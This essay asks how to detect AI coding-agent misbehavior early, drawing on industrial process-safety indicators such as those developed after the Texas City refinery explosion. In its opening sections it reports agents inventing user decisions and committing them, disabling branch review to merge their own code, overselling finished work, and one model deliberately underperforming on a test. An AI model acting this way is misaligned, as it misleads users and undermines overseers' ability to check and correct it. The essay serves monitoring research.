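# Leading indicators of misbehavior in deployed AI agents, and what process safety learned about warning signs

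## Leading and lagging indicators, and the human correction of AI agents

A leading indicator is a measurement that should change before harm occurs, early enough for someone to act on it. A lagging indicator counts harm or failure that has already happened. Engineers in the oil, gas and chemical industries use both to judge whether a plant is drifting toward a fire or an explosion. The same question now comes up for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools over many steps, for example to run code or send messages. Much of the public evidence on how agents go wrong in ordinary use comes from people correcting them, and a correction is a lagging indicator. It is still unclear which earlier signals could warn of trouble and how good the evidence is for each one.

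### A session with sixteen empty answers

The AI research lab Transluce describes a useful case in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions. A user started a planning workflow. It required the agent to interview the user through a question tool and to write the answers into a file that other agents would later treat as settled. The tool had a fault, and the session went like this:

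1. The first question comes back with an empty acknowledgment. The agent does not mention this. Its written reasoning names an option that the user supposedly chose.
2. The same thing happens fifteen more times. Each time the agent repeats the invented answer back as the user's decision.
3. The agent writes the decisions file and commits it, which means saving it to the project's version history.
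4. It presents a summary headed "Decisions Captured", with a dozen specific product decisions.
5. The user objects, "really confused" about where the answers came from.
6. The agent admits that it made the decisions up, and the commit comes out again.

The correction comes at step 5, but a warning sign was visible at step 1, before the agent had written anything to the project. A tool returned an empty result, and the agent's next line of reasoning attributed a specific choice to the user. A fairly simple program could have compared the two. The delay did little harm this time because the file was on a side branch and the user read the summary. If another agent had read the file first, it would have built on decisions that nobody had made.

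The signal is easy to pick out once one knows how the session ended. Transluce did not count how many sessions contain an empty tool reply and then go well, so nobody can say whether empty replies are a warning sign or just a nuisance.

### Misbehavior, corrections and precursors

Misbehavior is agent conduct that breaks instructions, exceeds the agent's authority or misreports its work, whether or not anyone notices. Researchers often use a narrower definition. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 coding sessions and counted a case of "misalignment" only where the developer visibly pushed back. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a broader definition, calling a system misaligned whenever its behavior diverges from what its developers or users intended. This includes a chatbot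 that advises someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

A correction is a message or action by which a person tells the agent that it has gone wrong. The correction rate is the share of turns or sessions in which a person corrects, rejects or interrupts the agent, though studies differ on what they count. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions, counts it as pushback when the user redirects the agent or supplies missing information, undoes or refuses its work, or reports that the result is broken. It counts interruptions separately. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replays recorded sessions with new agents and looks for actions that the user corrected, objected to or reverted. *SWE-chat* reports pushback or interruption on about half of all turns, but a good part of that may be ordinary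 steering, because a user who supplies a missing detail has not necessarily caught any misbehavior.

A precursor is an event or condition that tends to come before a worse one and makes it more likely. The empty tool reply may be one. A barrier is a device, procedure or check meant to stop a hazard from becoming an accident, such as mandatory code review for a coding agent. If a barrier or luck prevents the harm, the event is a near miss.

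Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on which harm one has in mind. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with visible misalignment, the next session in the same project also had some 52% of the time, against 34% after a clean session. A correction therefore lags the misbehavior that provoked it and may lead the misbehavior of the following session. (Or some projects are simply harder than others, which would produce the same pattern.)

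### Process safety and personal safety

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants. Personal safety means preventing falls, cuts, vehicle accidents and other injuries to individuals at work. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), illustrates the difference with Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia. The plant had an impeccable record on injuries that cause lost working time, but it managed its major hazards quite poorly, and it exploded. Hopkins thinks an unusual cold-temperature incident before the explosion should have served as a warning, but it did not. Most injuries have nothing to do with the process, so the injury rate did not reflect the danger, just as the days an airline's staff lose to injuries do not measure its flight safety.

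Correction rates could mislead in the same way. Tang and colleagues sorted 16,118 episodes by their consequences. In 90.5%, the developer lost only effort or trust, and in eleven episodes the agent did damage that was hard to reverse. A correction rate mostly measures minor, everyday problems, so rare destructive commands could become several times more common and barely change it.

Counting the disasters themselves does not work either, at least at a single site, because a plant can go many years without an explosion, and one explosion is too few to establish a rate. Hopkins advises counting something more frequent, such as losses of containment, which are unplanned releases of material from a vessel or pipe. But he would use events only as far removed from the harm as necessary to have enough to count. If Chinese coal mines held more safety audits every year but the death rate stayed the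 same, safety would not have improved.

### Why a correction comes late

A correction exists only after the agent acts, a person notices, and that person says so somewhere the log records it.

Users sometimes intervene before any damage is done. In SWE-chat, the call an agent makes to leave planning mode accounts for 14.7% of the last tool calls before an interruption, but only about 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues interpret this as users stepping in between the plan and the first change to the code. This is the only case where a human correction comes close to being a leading indicator, and it depends on the agent having shown a plan.

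Otherwise someone has to discover the problem. One developer in Tang and colleagues' data asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item, and the agent reported that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried the feature, and it failed because a database column did not exist. Many users never discover the failure. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it marked 62,557 as failures. In 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and a monitor that relies on complaints would have caught 12%. The 79% figure is probably too high for agents, because in 63% of all the conversations the user wrote only one message and had no chance to complain in a later one. Among the longer conversations, the user gave no overt sign in 50% of failures.

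The log also misses some failures. If a developer rejects the output without comment or fixes the code by hand, the log contains no correction for researchers to find. Tang and colleagues note that this loss is uneven, because users tend to complain when an agent breaks rules or oversteps, but often just repair small coding errors themselves. Sessions that users abandon altogether never reach SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues calculate that average session success would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100 if a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and each deserved a zero.

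Even after the user complains, the median repair takes three user turns and 19 tool calls, according to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). In one case the user doubted a report of completed work because the pull request, the proposed change to the shared code, still showed conflicts, which software could have detected before the user did.

So the evidence is often in the records before anyone complains. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence, and METR, which evaluates AI models, concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents if developers applied it. This is encouraging, but a catalog of known incidents cannot include the ones that nobody caught, and METR says it cannot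 rule out much more severe cases. Developers who can find an act in the log may also still be unable to predict it.

### Four tests for an indicator

Any proposed leading indicator for agents should pass four tests.

1. It moves before the harm. This requires someone to name the harm. If the harm in the planning session is the false record, the "Decisions Captured" summary comes too late. If the harm is another agent building on that record, the summary is still early.
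2. It predicts the harm better than the base rate does. The base rate is how often the harm occurs at all. Transluce found severe cases of agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A forecaster who answers "no" every time would be right about 98% of the time and would be no use to anyone.
3. It leaves time to act. In another of Transluce's cases, an agent removed the review requirement from a project's main branch, merged its own unreviewed code, and put the requirement back. The merge then set off an automatic deployment. Removing the requirement was a glaring signal, but the merge was the agent's next move, so only an automatic block could have used it.
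4. It stays informative once someone judges people or models by it. Hopkins warns that any consequence attached to an indicator gives people a reason to manage the indicator. A company that rewards managers for the number of staff trained may get shorter courses. He trusts counts of equipment failure more, because understating those takes actual dishonesty. A correction rate looks weak on this test: a team that wants a low one can simply review less.

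### Judging an alarm

The tests about prediction and timing use arithmetic. Suppose we check a batch of sessions for a warning signal. A hit is a session where the signal fires and harm follows. A miss is a session where harm occurs without a signal. A false alarm is a session where the signal fires but no harm follows, and a quiet pass is a session with neither.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
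| Base rate | How often the harm occurs at all | (hits + misses) ÷ all sessions |
| Sensitivity | Share of harmful sessions on which the signal fires | hits ÷ (hits + misses) |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless sessions on which the signal fires | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + quiet passes) |
| Share of alarms that are true | How often an alarm means harm | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) |
| Lead time | Interval between the warning and the harm | time of harm − time of warning |

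People often confuse the third and fourth rows. A false alarm rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of alarms are false. Writing S for sensitivity, F for the false alarm rate and B for the base rate, the link between them is:

share of alarms that are true = (S × B) ÷ (S × B + F × (1 − B))

This is higher than B exactly when S is larger than F, meaning the signal fires on a larger share of harmful sessions than of harmless ones. That is a weak requirement. An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by S ÷ F, so that ratio determines how informative the alarm is. If harm is rare, the odds start low, and most alarms can be false even when the ratio is high.

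The unit of counting also matters. SWE-chat sessions average more than a hundred tool calls, so a signal checked at every call has more than a hundred chances to raise a false alarm in an average session. Lead time helps only if it is longer than the time someone needs to see the alarm, decide and step in.

Hits and misses can also be miscounted. If researchers learn of misbehavior only through corrections, they will record any that nobody noticed as acceptable behavior. A signal that fired on it then counts as a false alarm, and a signal that missed it counts as correctly silent. Such a study measures how well the signal predicts corrections.

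### What plants and agents have in common

The process industries are a useful comparison because they faced the same problem first. Their worst harms are rare, and their barriers fail in small ways far more often than they fail completely. Accidents such as the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery led them to look for indicators that would change before a serious accident, and they have since had time to debate whether those indicators worked.

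One weakness of the comparison is that AI agents change faster than plants. A plant's leaks this year come from largely the same pipes as last year's, but developers replace models within months. Between the April and September 2026 releases of SWE-chat, the share of sessions from Anthropic's agent Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that survived into users' commits rose from 44% to 59%. An alarm threshold tuned in April would have applied to a different mix of agents by September.

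The other difference is that a model can react to inspection, as plant staff may, while a pipe cannot. CSIS recounts a staged experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which a model taking a chemistry test found a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well, and reasoned that it should get only some of the answers right. CSIS also warns that future models may learn to omit or hide parts of their written reasoning, which is where the first invented choice appeared in the session with the sixteen empty answers.

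## What accident investigations found about warning signs

Much of the process industries' work on indicators goes back to the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Its investigators collected over 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews, and they concluded that warning signs of a disaster had been present for several years.

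### How the tower overflowed

The accident began in a 170-foot distillation tower that operators were restarting after a month of maintenance. Only the bottom few feet of the tower should fill with liquid, so the level transmitter could measure only a five-foot span near the bottom. The startup procedure told operators to send liquid out to storage while they pumped more in. That morning an operator closed the outlet valve, and operators pumped liquid into the tower for over three hours without letting any out.

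| Time | Reading in the control room | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5:00 a.m. | 99% | 9.0 feet | 13.3 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.7 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Investigators worked out why the transmitter's reading fell as the tower filled. The transmitter measured the upward force of the liquid on a body hanging in it. Once the body was fully submerged, adding liquid didn't change the reading, but heating the liquid lowered it, because hot liquid is less dense and supports the body less. The calibration data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower held a different fluid. On that calibration, a transmitter fully submerged in the correct fluid at 300°F reads 78%, which is what the operators saw just before the tower overflowed.

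At 1:14 p.m. the liquid spilled into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down its side. The weight of the liquid raised the pressure at the bottom of the pipe, and three relief valves opened for six minutes. The valves emptied into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such discharges. The drum, a 1950s design, vented through an open stack with no flare to burn off the vapor. The drum also overfilled, and liquid shot out of the stack. The vapor cloud exploded at 1:20, most likely because an idling diesel pickup backfired. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

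Several barriers should have prevented this, and people at the refinery already knew that some of them were broken:

- **Level transmitter.** Staff had called it troublesome months earlier. During the maintenance period workers replaced leaking valves so that technicians could get at it, and then nobody repaired or calibrated it.
- **Sight glass.** This was a window for checking the level by eye. It was too dirty to see through, and managers knew.
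- **Second high-level alarm.** The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. The second was an independent device set about four inches higher, and it stayed silent because its parts had worn. That silence was a clue ten hours before the explosion.
- **Blowdown drum alarm.** It had a damaged float. Technicians often tested it by pushing the float up with a rod, which hid the damage.
- **Alarm checks.** The day before the startup, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was not enough time.
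- **Supervision.** The supervisor left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency and nobody qualified took over.

The drum alarm is a hard case for indicator design because a refinery that counted completed alarm tests would have counted this one as a pass.

The best warning that day would have come from comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out, which required no new instrument. Liquid was entering the tower and not leaving, but the screen the operator was watching displayed only the outgoing flow. An alarm set to sound after half an hour of this imbalance would have left almost three hours to act.

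### What BP's managers were counting

BP mostly tracked safety at its Texas City refinery by counting injuries. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the refinery's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history and about a third of the average for oil refineries, even though three workers died there that year. The standard US rate leaves out deaths, while BP's version included them but counted a death the same as any other injury. In 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus program. Safety had a weight of 10% in the program, and cost categories had 50%.

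BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining said that senior executives had considered intervening further at the Texas City refinery but did not because injury rates had improved. This is the investigation's most direct evidence that a bad indicator did harm.

Other figures pointed the other way, and BP had them:

- 23 workers had died at the site in the 30 years before the explosion.
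- Losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.
- By the end of 2004 the site had completed only 33% of the action items from its process safety incident investigations.
- An internal study in 2002 found many overdue inspections, and in 2004 the refinery ranked 79th of 82 in the country on the share of time its equipment was available to run.

Completion of all process safety action items fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The process safety manager noted that the decline came after the company took this measure out of the bonus formula in 2003. People may have done less of the work once it no longer counted toward their bonuses, or some of the items in the 95% may have been completed only on paper. I don't fully trust the earlier figure, because consultants who surveyed the site shortly before the explosion found a habit of ticking boxes.

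Nobody collected the measurements most closely related to the accident. BP had software for recording when a unit ran outside its safe limits, but nobody had activated its reporting feature, and the unit had no upper limit for the tower's liquid level anyway. Investigators had to reconstruct the history from stored process data. They found that the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range in 15 of the 19 previous startups, over five years, and had stayed there for more than an hour in eight of them.

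The blowdown drum had also been involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. Two were fires at the stack, and six were flammable vapor clouds at or near ground level. Three of the eight were not recorded in any company database, and the refinery investigated only two or three of the eight as safety incidents (the agency gives both numbers).

Staff also gave explicit warnings. The consultants reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" in January 2005. In February the site's safety manager wrote in an email that the refinery was "on the verge of something bigger happening". A business plan dated 15 March warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Two days later the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

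The business plan's seemingly accurate forecast was little more than the site's base rate of 23 deaths in 30 years, or about one every 16 months. The accident's location was even harder to foresee. A 2003 study listed the site's 80 greatest major accident risks, but included neither the unit that exploded nor any blowdown drum.

### The Baker Panel

In August 2005 the US Chemical Safety Board issued the first urgent recommendation in its history, asking BP to set up an independent panel on its safety culture. BP appointed an eleven-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel examined all five of BP's US refineries but left it to others to investigate the causes of the Texas City explosion. In *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007) warn that a long time without an accident does not necessarily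 mean that all is well, and that "people can forget to be afraid".

One member, a retired admiral who had directed the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, summarized the findings for Congress. Bowman (2007) explains in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman* that BP took improving injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable, which gave it false confidence. Other companies used injury rates in the same way. BP also tracked some figures relevant to process safety, but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied.

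BP also combined data from different refineries as it moved up the company, so the formal reports that reached senior levels no longer showed each refinery separately. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a 2004 report to BP's chief executive that described "real advancements" in safety across the refining business but left out the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

In Recommendation 7, the panel said BP should develop, maintain and periodically update an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators, for use by everyone from refining managers to the board of directors. It also said BP should work with the Chemical Safety Board, industry, labor organizations and others on a consensus set for refining and chemicals. The Chemical Safety Board made a similar request to the American Petroleum Institute and the steelworkers' union, which led to the industry standard API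 RP 754. Hopkins later criticized the way the panel defined leading and lagging indicators. A more basic limitation is that, according to Bowman, the panel based its findings on its review of BP, good industry practice and its members' own expertise. That is a reasonable basis for advice, but it does not show that any particular indicator predicts accidents.

### Longford and Deepwater Horizon

People arguing about injury rates often cite two other accidents alongside Texas City. One is the explosion on 25 September 1998 at Esso's Longford gas plant, which had an impeccable record on lost-time injuries. The explosion killed two workers and injured eight. A flow of warm oil had stopped, and a heat exchanger became so cold that its steel turned brittle. The exchanger broke when operators let warm oil back in. The earlier cold-temperature incident that Hopkins singles out was a warning of this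 hazard, but an injury count could not include it.

On 20 April 2010, the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. In EHS Today's *Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*, the Chemical Safety Board investigator Cheryl MacKenzie sees an "eerie resemblance" between the two disasters. On the day of the blowout, officials from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, were praising the crew for its low rate of personal injuries. At Texas City, contractors had just returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating their injury record when the explosion occurred. Hours before the Macondo blowout, the rig's crew had evidence of the real danger from a pressure test, which indicated that the well was not sealed, but they explained the result away.

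These cases show that a plant with a low injury rate can still explode, but they don't show that injury rates are useless for predicting explosions. After a 1989 explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, the federal workplace safety regulator OSHA noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures. If most plants in an industry have good injury records, most of the plants that explode will have had good records too, even if a bad record raises the risk somewhat.

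OSHA continued to use injury rates to decide where to send inspectors. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, federal inspectors made no planned process safety inspections of the most comprehensive type at any oil refinery between 1995 and March 2005.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Investigators start from the accident and work backward, which is a good way to find out whether there was a warning signal, who had seen it, how much time was left and what people did about it. Working backward can also establish the mechanism. The Texas City investigators tested the level transmitter in three fluids in a workshop, which left little doubt about why its reading fell.

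Accident investigations cannot provide the false alarm rate of warning signs, because nobody funds a two-million-dollar investigation of a refinery that had broken alarms, overdue inspections and a frightened workforce but no explosion. Such refineries may be rare or common, and the more common they are, the less useful those warning signs are. Catalogs of AI agent incidents cannot provide a false alarm rate either.

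Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. At Texas City, a vent valve had failed to respond twice before the startup, and under BP's own rules this should have stopped the startup. Investigators found that the valve did not directly contribute to the overfilling, though in hindsight it seems like one of the warnings. If the explosion had started somewhere else in the refinery, a different set of neglected repairs would now look like the obvious warnings.

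The 19 earlier startups are valuable because they include cases where nothing terrible happened. Together with the startup that ended in the explosion, they allow a rough version of the calculation from the previous section:

| Warning sign | Earlier startups with the sign | Share of all startups with the sign that ended in an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Level above the transmitter's range | 15 of 19 | 1 of 16 (6%) |
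| Level above the range for more than an hour | 8 of 19 | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| None (base rate) | n/a | 1 of 20 (5%) |

These percentages show that by March 2005 an operator could have learned from experience that the level usually goes off the scale and nothing happens. They are not serious estimates of risk, because they include only one explosion. The first sign barely improves on the base rate. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers the earlier startups near misses and thinks investigating them could have led to better instruments and procedures. This is plausible, since an overfull tower is dangerous whether or not it overflows. However, the liquid had never risen as high as it did in March 2005. Its actual height would probably have been a much better signal, but the transmitter could not measure it.

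BP's other refineries offer a second, rougher comparison. Bowman reports that the panel found poor operating discipline, tolerance of serious deviations from safe practice and apparent complacency about serious risks at all five BP refineries, including Texas City, although the safety culture was much better at some than at others. None of the other four had suffered a disaster on the scale of Texas City's. In December 2005 the refinery in Whiting, Indiana, also overfilled a distillation tower during a startup, again with a failed level transmitter and a closed outlet, and flames shot out of two furnaces. The Texas City investigators mention this incident because it resembled the one they were investigating, and readers might not have heard of it otherwise.

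Some evidence supports the broader warnings about Texas City. A pipe failure in March 2004 caused a fire and $30 million of damage after the refinery had skipped a recommended inspection. Two further serious incidents followed elsewhere on the site in July and August 2005. The people who worried about the condition of the equipment were therefore right about more than one accident. To learn how often such worries are right, someone would have to record them in advance at many plants and keep the records even from plants where nothing happened.

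## The indicator sets that the process industries built

In 2000, before Texas City, BP had three serious incidents at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, and it acknowledged afterward that it needed to measure how well it controlled its major hazards. BP's managers and executives had absorbed little of this lesson by 2005, according to CSB (2012), the transcript of a public hearing on safety indicators that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) held in Houston.

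Grangemouth led to a British guide on process safety indicators, which starts from the barriers at a particular plant. Texas City led to an American standard, which starts from events that every plant can count in the same way.

### A pair of indicators for each barrier

*Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006) is voluntary guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE asks a company to list what could go wrong and which barriers should prevent it, and then to choose two kinds of indicator for each important barrier. The leading indicator comes from routine checks that people are doing the critical work as intended. The lagging indicator counts the times the barrier failed. A barrier can fail without hurting anyone or even releasing any material, so HSE's lagging indicators can still warn of a major accident.

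HSE's worked example is a chemical storage site with 160 tanks, where overfilling is one of the hazards. For a high-level alarm on one of those tanks, the method would go roughly like this:

1. Name the accident and its causes. A tank overflows while a ship is unloading, perhaps because an instrument failed or someone sent the liquid to the wrong tank.
2. Say what success looks like. The alarm sounds whenever the liquid reaches the set level, and the operator stops the transfer in time.
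3. Choose a lagging indicator, such as the number of times the liquid passed the set level and the alarm stayed silent.
4. Choose one or two leading indicators, such as the share of alarms that work when technicians test them and the share of alarm repairs finished on time.
5. Set a tolerance for each leading indicator, which is the point where senior managers must hear about it. HSE wants the management team to set this, and not the person responsible for the work.
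6. Follow up every failure and every breach of a tolerance.

The lagging indicator in step 3 would have caught the silent second alarm at Texas City if anyone had been counting.

Step 4 is harder than it looks. For inspection and maintenance, HSE chooses the share of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when inspected. This is much closer to the outcome that matters than the more obvious indicator, the share of inspections completed on schedule, which HSE notes that companies often use. HSE's choice is sensible, but it depends on realistic tests. The blowdown drum alarm at Texas City, which had a damaged float, would probably have passed on both measures.

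HSE also explains how to interpret disagreement between the two kinds of indicator. If the leading indicators look good but the lagging one looks bad, the barrier probably doesn't work even when people follow the plan. If the leading indicators look bad but the lagging one looks fine, HSE thinks the leading ones are probably too far removed from the control that matters.

This last piece of advice is risky because a plant with many overdue repairs may have had no failures only because its neglected equipment has not broken yet. A manager who follows HSE could discard an indicator just when its warning is correct. The risk is smaller if the lagging indicator includes minor failures, since those should appear fairly soon.

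HSE reports that companies using such indicators felt more assured about their risks and saved money by dropping useless measurements. This is weak evidence that the indicators work, since BP's executives also felt assured in 2004, the year before the Texas City refinery explosion.

### Four tiers of events

The American Petroleum Institute (API) published the first edition of its Recommended Practice 754 in April 2010. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, maintains a matching guide so that companies using either document count the same events. API (2026) announced the fourth and current edition of the standard on 6 August 2026. The definitions and thresholds below come from CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), which matches the third edition (2021).

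| Tier | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with greater consequences | A death, or an injury that keeps a worker off work; an official evacuation of the community; a fire that does at least $100,000 of direct damage; a leak of at least 500 kg of flammable gas within an hour |
| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences | An injury that needs more than first aid; a fire that does $2,500 to $100,000 of damage; an outdoor leak of 50 to 500 kg of flammable gas within an hour |
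| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve opens; pressure goes beyond its safe limit; an inspector finds a pipe wall too thin |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | Overdue action items; late inspections; missed training |

The definitions for Tiers 1 and 2 are precise. A worker's fall from a ladder at a refinery does not count, however bad the injury, unless a chemical release caused the fall. The release thresholds depend on the material and are lower indoors. Outdoors, a leak of crude oil (other than the heaviest grades) counts as Tier 2 at 100 kg and Tier 1 at 1,000 kg. For the gases most dangerous to breathe, the outdoor thresholds are 0.5 kg and 5 kg.

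Under API's *Recommended Practice 754*, Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for nationwide public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use at each site. CCPS considers Tiers 3 and 4 too specific to each facility for comparisons between companies, but still recommends that every company choose indicators at all four levels. It also describes Tier 2 events as a leading indicator for Tier 1. Whether lower tiers predict higher ones has to be tested statistically and can't be settled by definition.

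Tier 3 is also hard to interpret. CCPS treats a rising number of near misses as a sign that something worse may be coming. But it reports that when a company starts a near-miss program, a rise in reports is at first a good sign, because it means people are paying more attention. A manager who sees the count double therefore needs to know whether the plant or the reporting changed. Automatic records, such as a log of every time a relief valve opens, avoid much of this problem.

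### The event rate

A large refinery will have more leaks than a small one, so API and CCPS divide the count by hours worked, including contractors' hours:

event rate = number of events ÷ total hours worked × 200,000

The 200,000 hours equal 100 people working for a year. Suppose a refinery has 1,000 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, or 2 million hours in total. If it has one Tier 1 event and four Tier 2 events that year, its Tier 1 rate is 1 ÷ 2,000,000 × 200,000 = 0.1, and its Tier 2 rate is 0.4.

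Hours worked is a convenient measure of size but not a very good measure of exposure to leaks, which depends more on the equipment and what flows through it. If the same refinery brings in contractors for a construction project and total hours rise by half, the same leak produces a Tier 1 rate of about 0.07 instead of 0.1.

The plain rate also gives a disaster the same weight as a moderate leak. CCPS therefore adds a severity score for Tier 1 events. An event can get 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories, for a maximum of 135: harm to people, damage from fire or explosion, amount released, disruption to the community and harm to the environment. API made this scoring mandatory in its 2021 edition, which should make the Tier 1 figures more informative. But because each category is capped at 27 points, an explosion that kills 15 workers gets the same score for harm to people as one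 that kills two.

### What companies choose to measure

The IChemE Safety Centre, an industry group led by the Institution of Chemical Engineers, published another set of ready-made leading indicators in 2015. Its headings include competence, engineering and design, human factors and culture. Many of the indicators, such as overdue inspections, demands on barriers and barriers that fail when tested, would fit into API's lower tiers.

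In 2013 CCPS asked its member companies what they used in practice. In CCPS's *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey*, 41 of the 43 companies that responded used leading indicators, and individual companies used anywhere from three to 28. This is a selection of the results:

| Indicator | Companies using it |
|---|---|
| Overdue or extended action items from audits | 34 |
| Overdue or extended action items from hazard analyses | 33 |
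| Safety-critical inspections completed on time | 31 |
| Demands on safety systems | 27 |
| Operation outside safe limits | 21 |
| Inspections or tests of vessels and pipes with unacceptable results | 18 |
| Failure to follow procedures or safe practices | 13 |
| Time in production with safety-critical equipment in a failed state | 7 |
| Startups after plant changes with no related safety problems | 5 |

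The most popular indicators measure whether people finished paperwork and inspections on time. HSE had replaced this type of indicator with something closer to the outcome. Only seven companies tracked how long they ran a plant with broken safety-critical equipment, though this would have been one of the most relevant numbers at Texas City. Companies probably chose the indicators that were easiest to collect. Most already have a database of action items with due dates, but to track broken equipment, someone has to decide which equipment is safety-critical and record exactly when it failed.

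CCPS also asked which indicators had been most effective at improving performance, and 31 companies answered. Their answers fell into three groups: following up on action items and inspections, learning from near misses and challenges to safety systems, and reporting the numbers to senior managers. The third is a way of using indicators and would presumably help with any of them. CCPS concluded that the industry was still "experimenting and discovering" which indicators were most valuable.

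Companies also disagreed about which indicators to drop. Those that some had dropped include the number of audit findings, the number of contractor audits, the average time to complete an incident investigation and attendance at safety committees. Fatigue risk management is listed both as a dropped indicator and as a new one that companies were considering.

Twelve of the 33 companies that answered a question about switching indicators said they did so once performance improved. Switching keeps attention on current problems, but performance on the old indicator may slip again. At Texas City, completion of safety action items slipped once it no longer counted toward bonuses. CCPS found that companies often kept collecting the old numbers, which at least lets them notice a decline.

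The survey is good evidence of what these companies measured but weak evidence of which indicators work. CCPS had more than 150 corporate members at the time, and those without leading indicators had less reason to respond. The survey collected opinions on effectiveness and did not compare them with the companies' accident records. A company that had worked hard on overdue action items would naturally report that the effort was worthwhile.

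### The dispute at the 2012 hearing

At the Houston hearing, Manuel Gomez, the CSB's director of recommendations, presented the agency's evaluation of the API standard. He welcomed its common definitions for Tiers 1 and 2 and its inclusion of contractors, who can make up half the workforce at a refinery. But the CSB had several objections, most of them about problems that any set of indicators for rare harms will face.

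The first was that single sites have too few events. A statistician working for the CSB calculated that at a site with 500 to 1,000 workers, the annual rate would often have to double before anyone could distinguish the change from chance. If the refinery in the example above averages one Tier 1 event a year over the long run and its safety never changes, it will still have no events in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26% (assuming the events are independent). A company that gave the refinery's manager a bonus for a year with no events and a reprimand for a year with two or more would mostly be responding to luck.

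Kelly Keim of ExxonMobil Chemical, who helped lead the API task groups, replied for the industry, stressing how quickly companies had adopted the standard. For 2011, companies with 92% of US refining capacity reported data to their trade association. Such wide reporting answers the objection for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't help the manager of one refinery. If 82 refineries each averaged one event a year, their total would usually be between about 64 and 100, so a drop of a third would stand out. Gomez agreed that Tiers 1 and 2 could track national performance.

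Gomez suggested counting more kinds of events, and Kim Nibarger of the United Steelworkers, the main refinery union, brought examples of what the standard left out:

- A feed line leaked 773 pounds of hydrocarbons over 24 hours. This did not count because too little escaped in any one hour.
- A motor failed and caught fire, and the unit shut down. The new motor alone cost more than $200,000, but no hydrocarbons escaped, so this did not count either.
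- The Texas City refinery burned off gas through its flare for 40 days in 2010. The flare worked as designed, so the public figures left this out too.

The one-hour rule makes sense for measuring severity, because a slow leak is less likely to form an explosive cloud. The feed line lost about 32 pounds an hour on average. But a slow leak may be just as good a warning about the state of the pipe as a fast one. The dispute comes from using one threshold for both purposes.

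Nibarger made a similar argument about relief valves. When one opens, the control system, the alarms and the automatic shutdowns have usually failed to bring the pressure down. The union wanted these events in a higher tier even if the gas went safely to a flare. API counts them in Tier 3 unless a large enough release also sprays out liquid, reaches an unsafe place or forces people to take shelter. Those exceptions would have put the discharge at Texas City in a higher tier. The union is right that the earlier, harmless openings are useful warnings, and a company can track them in Tier 3, but the public won't see that data.

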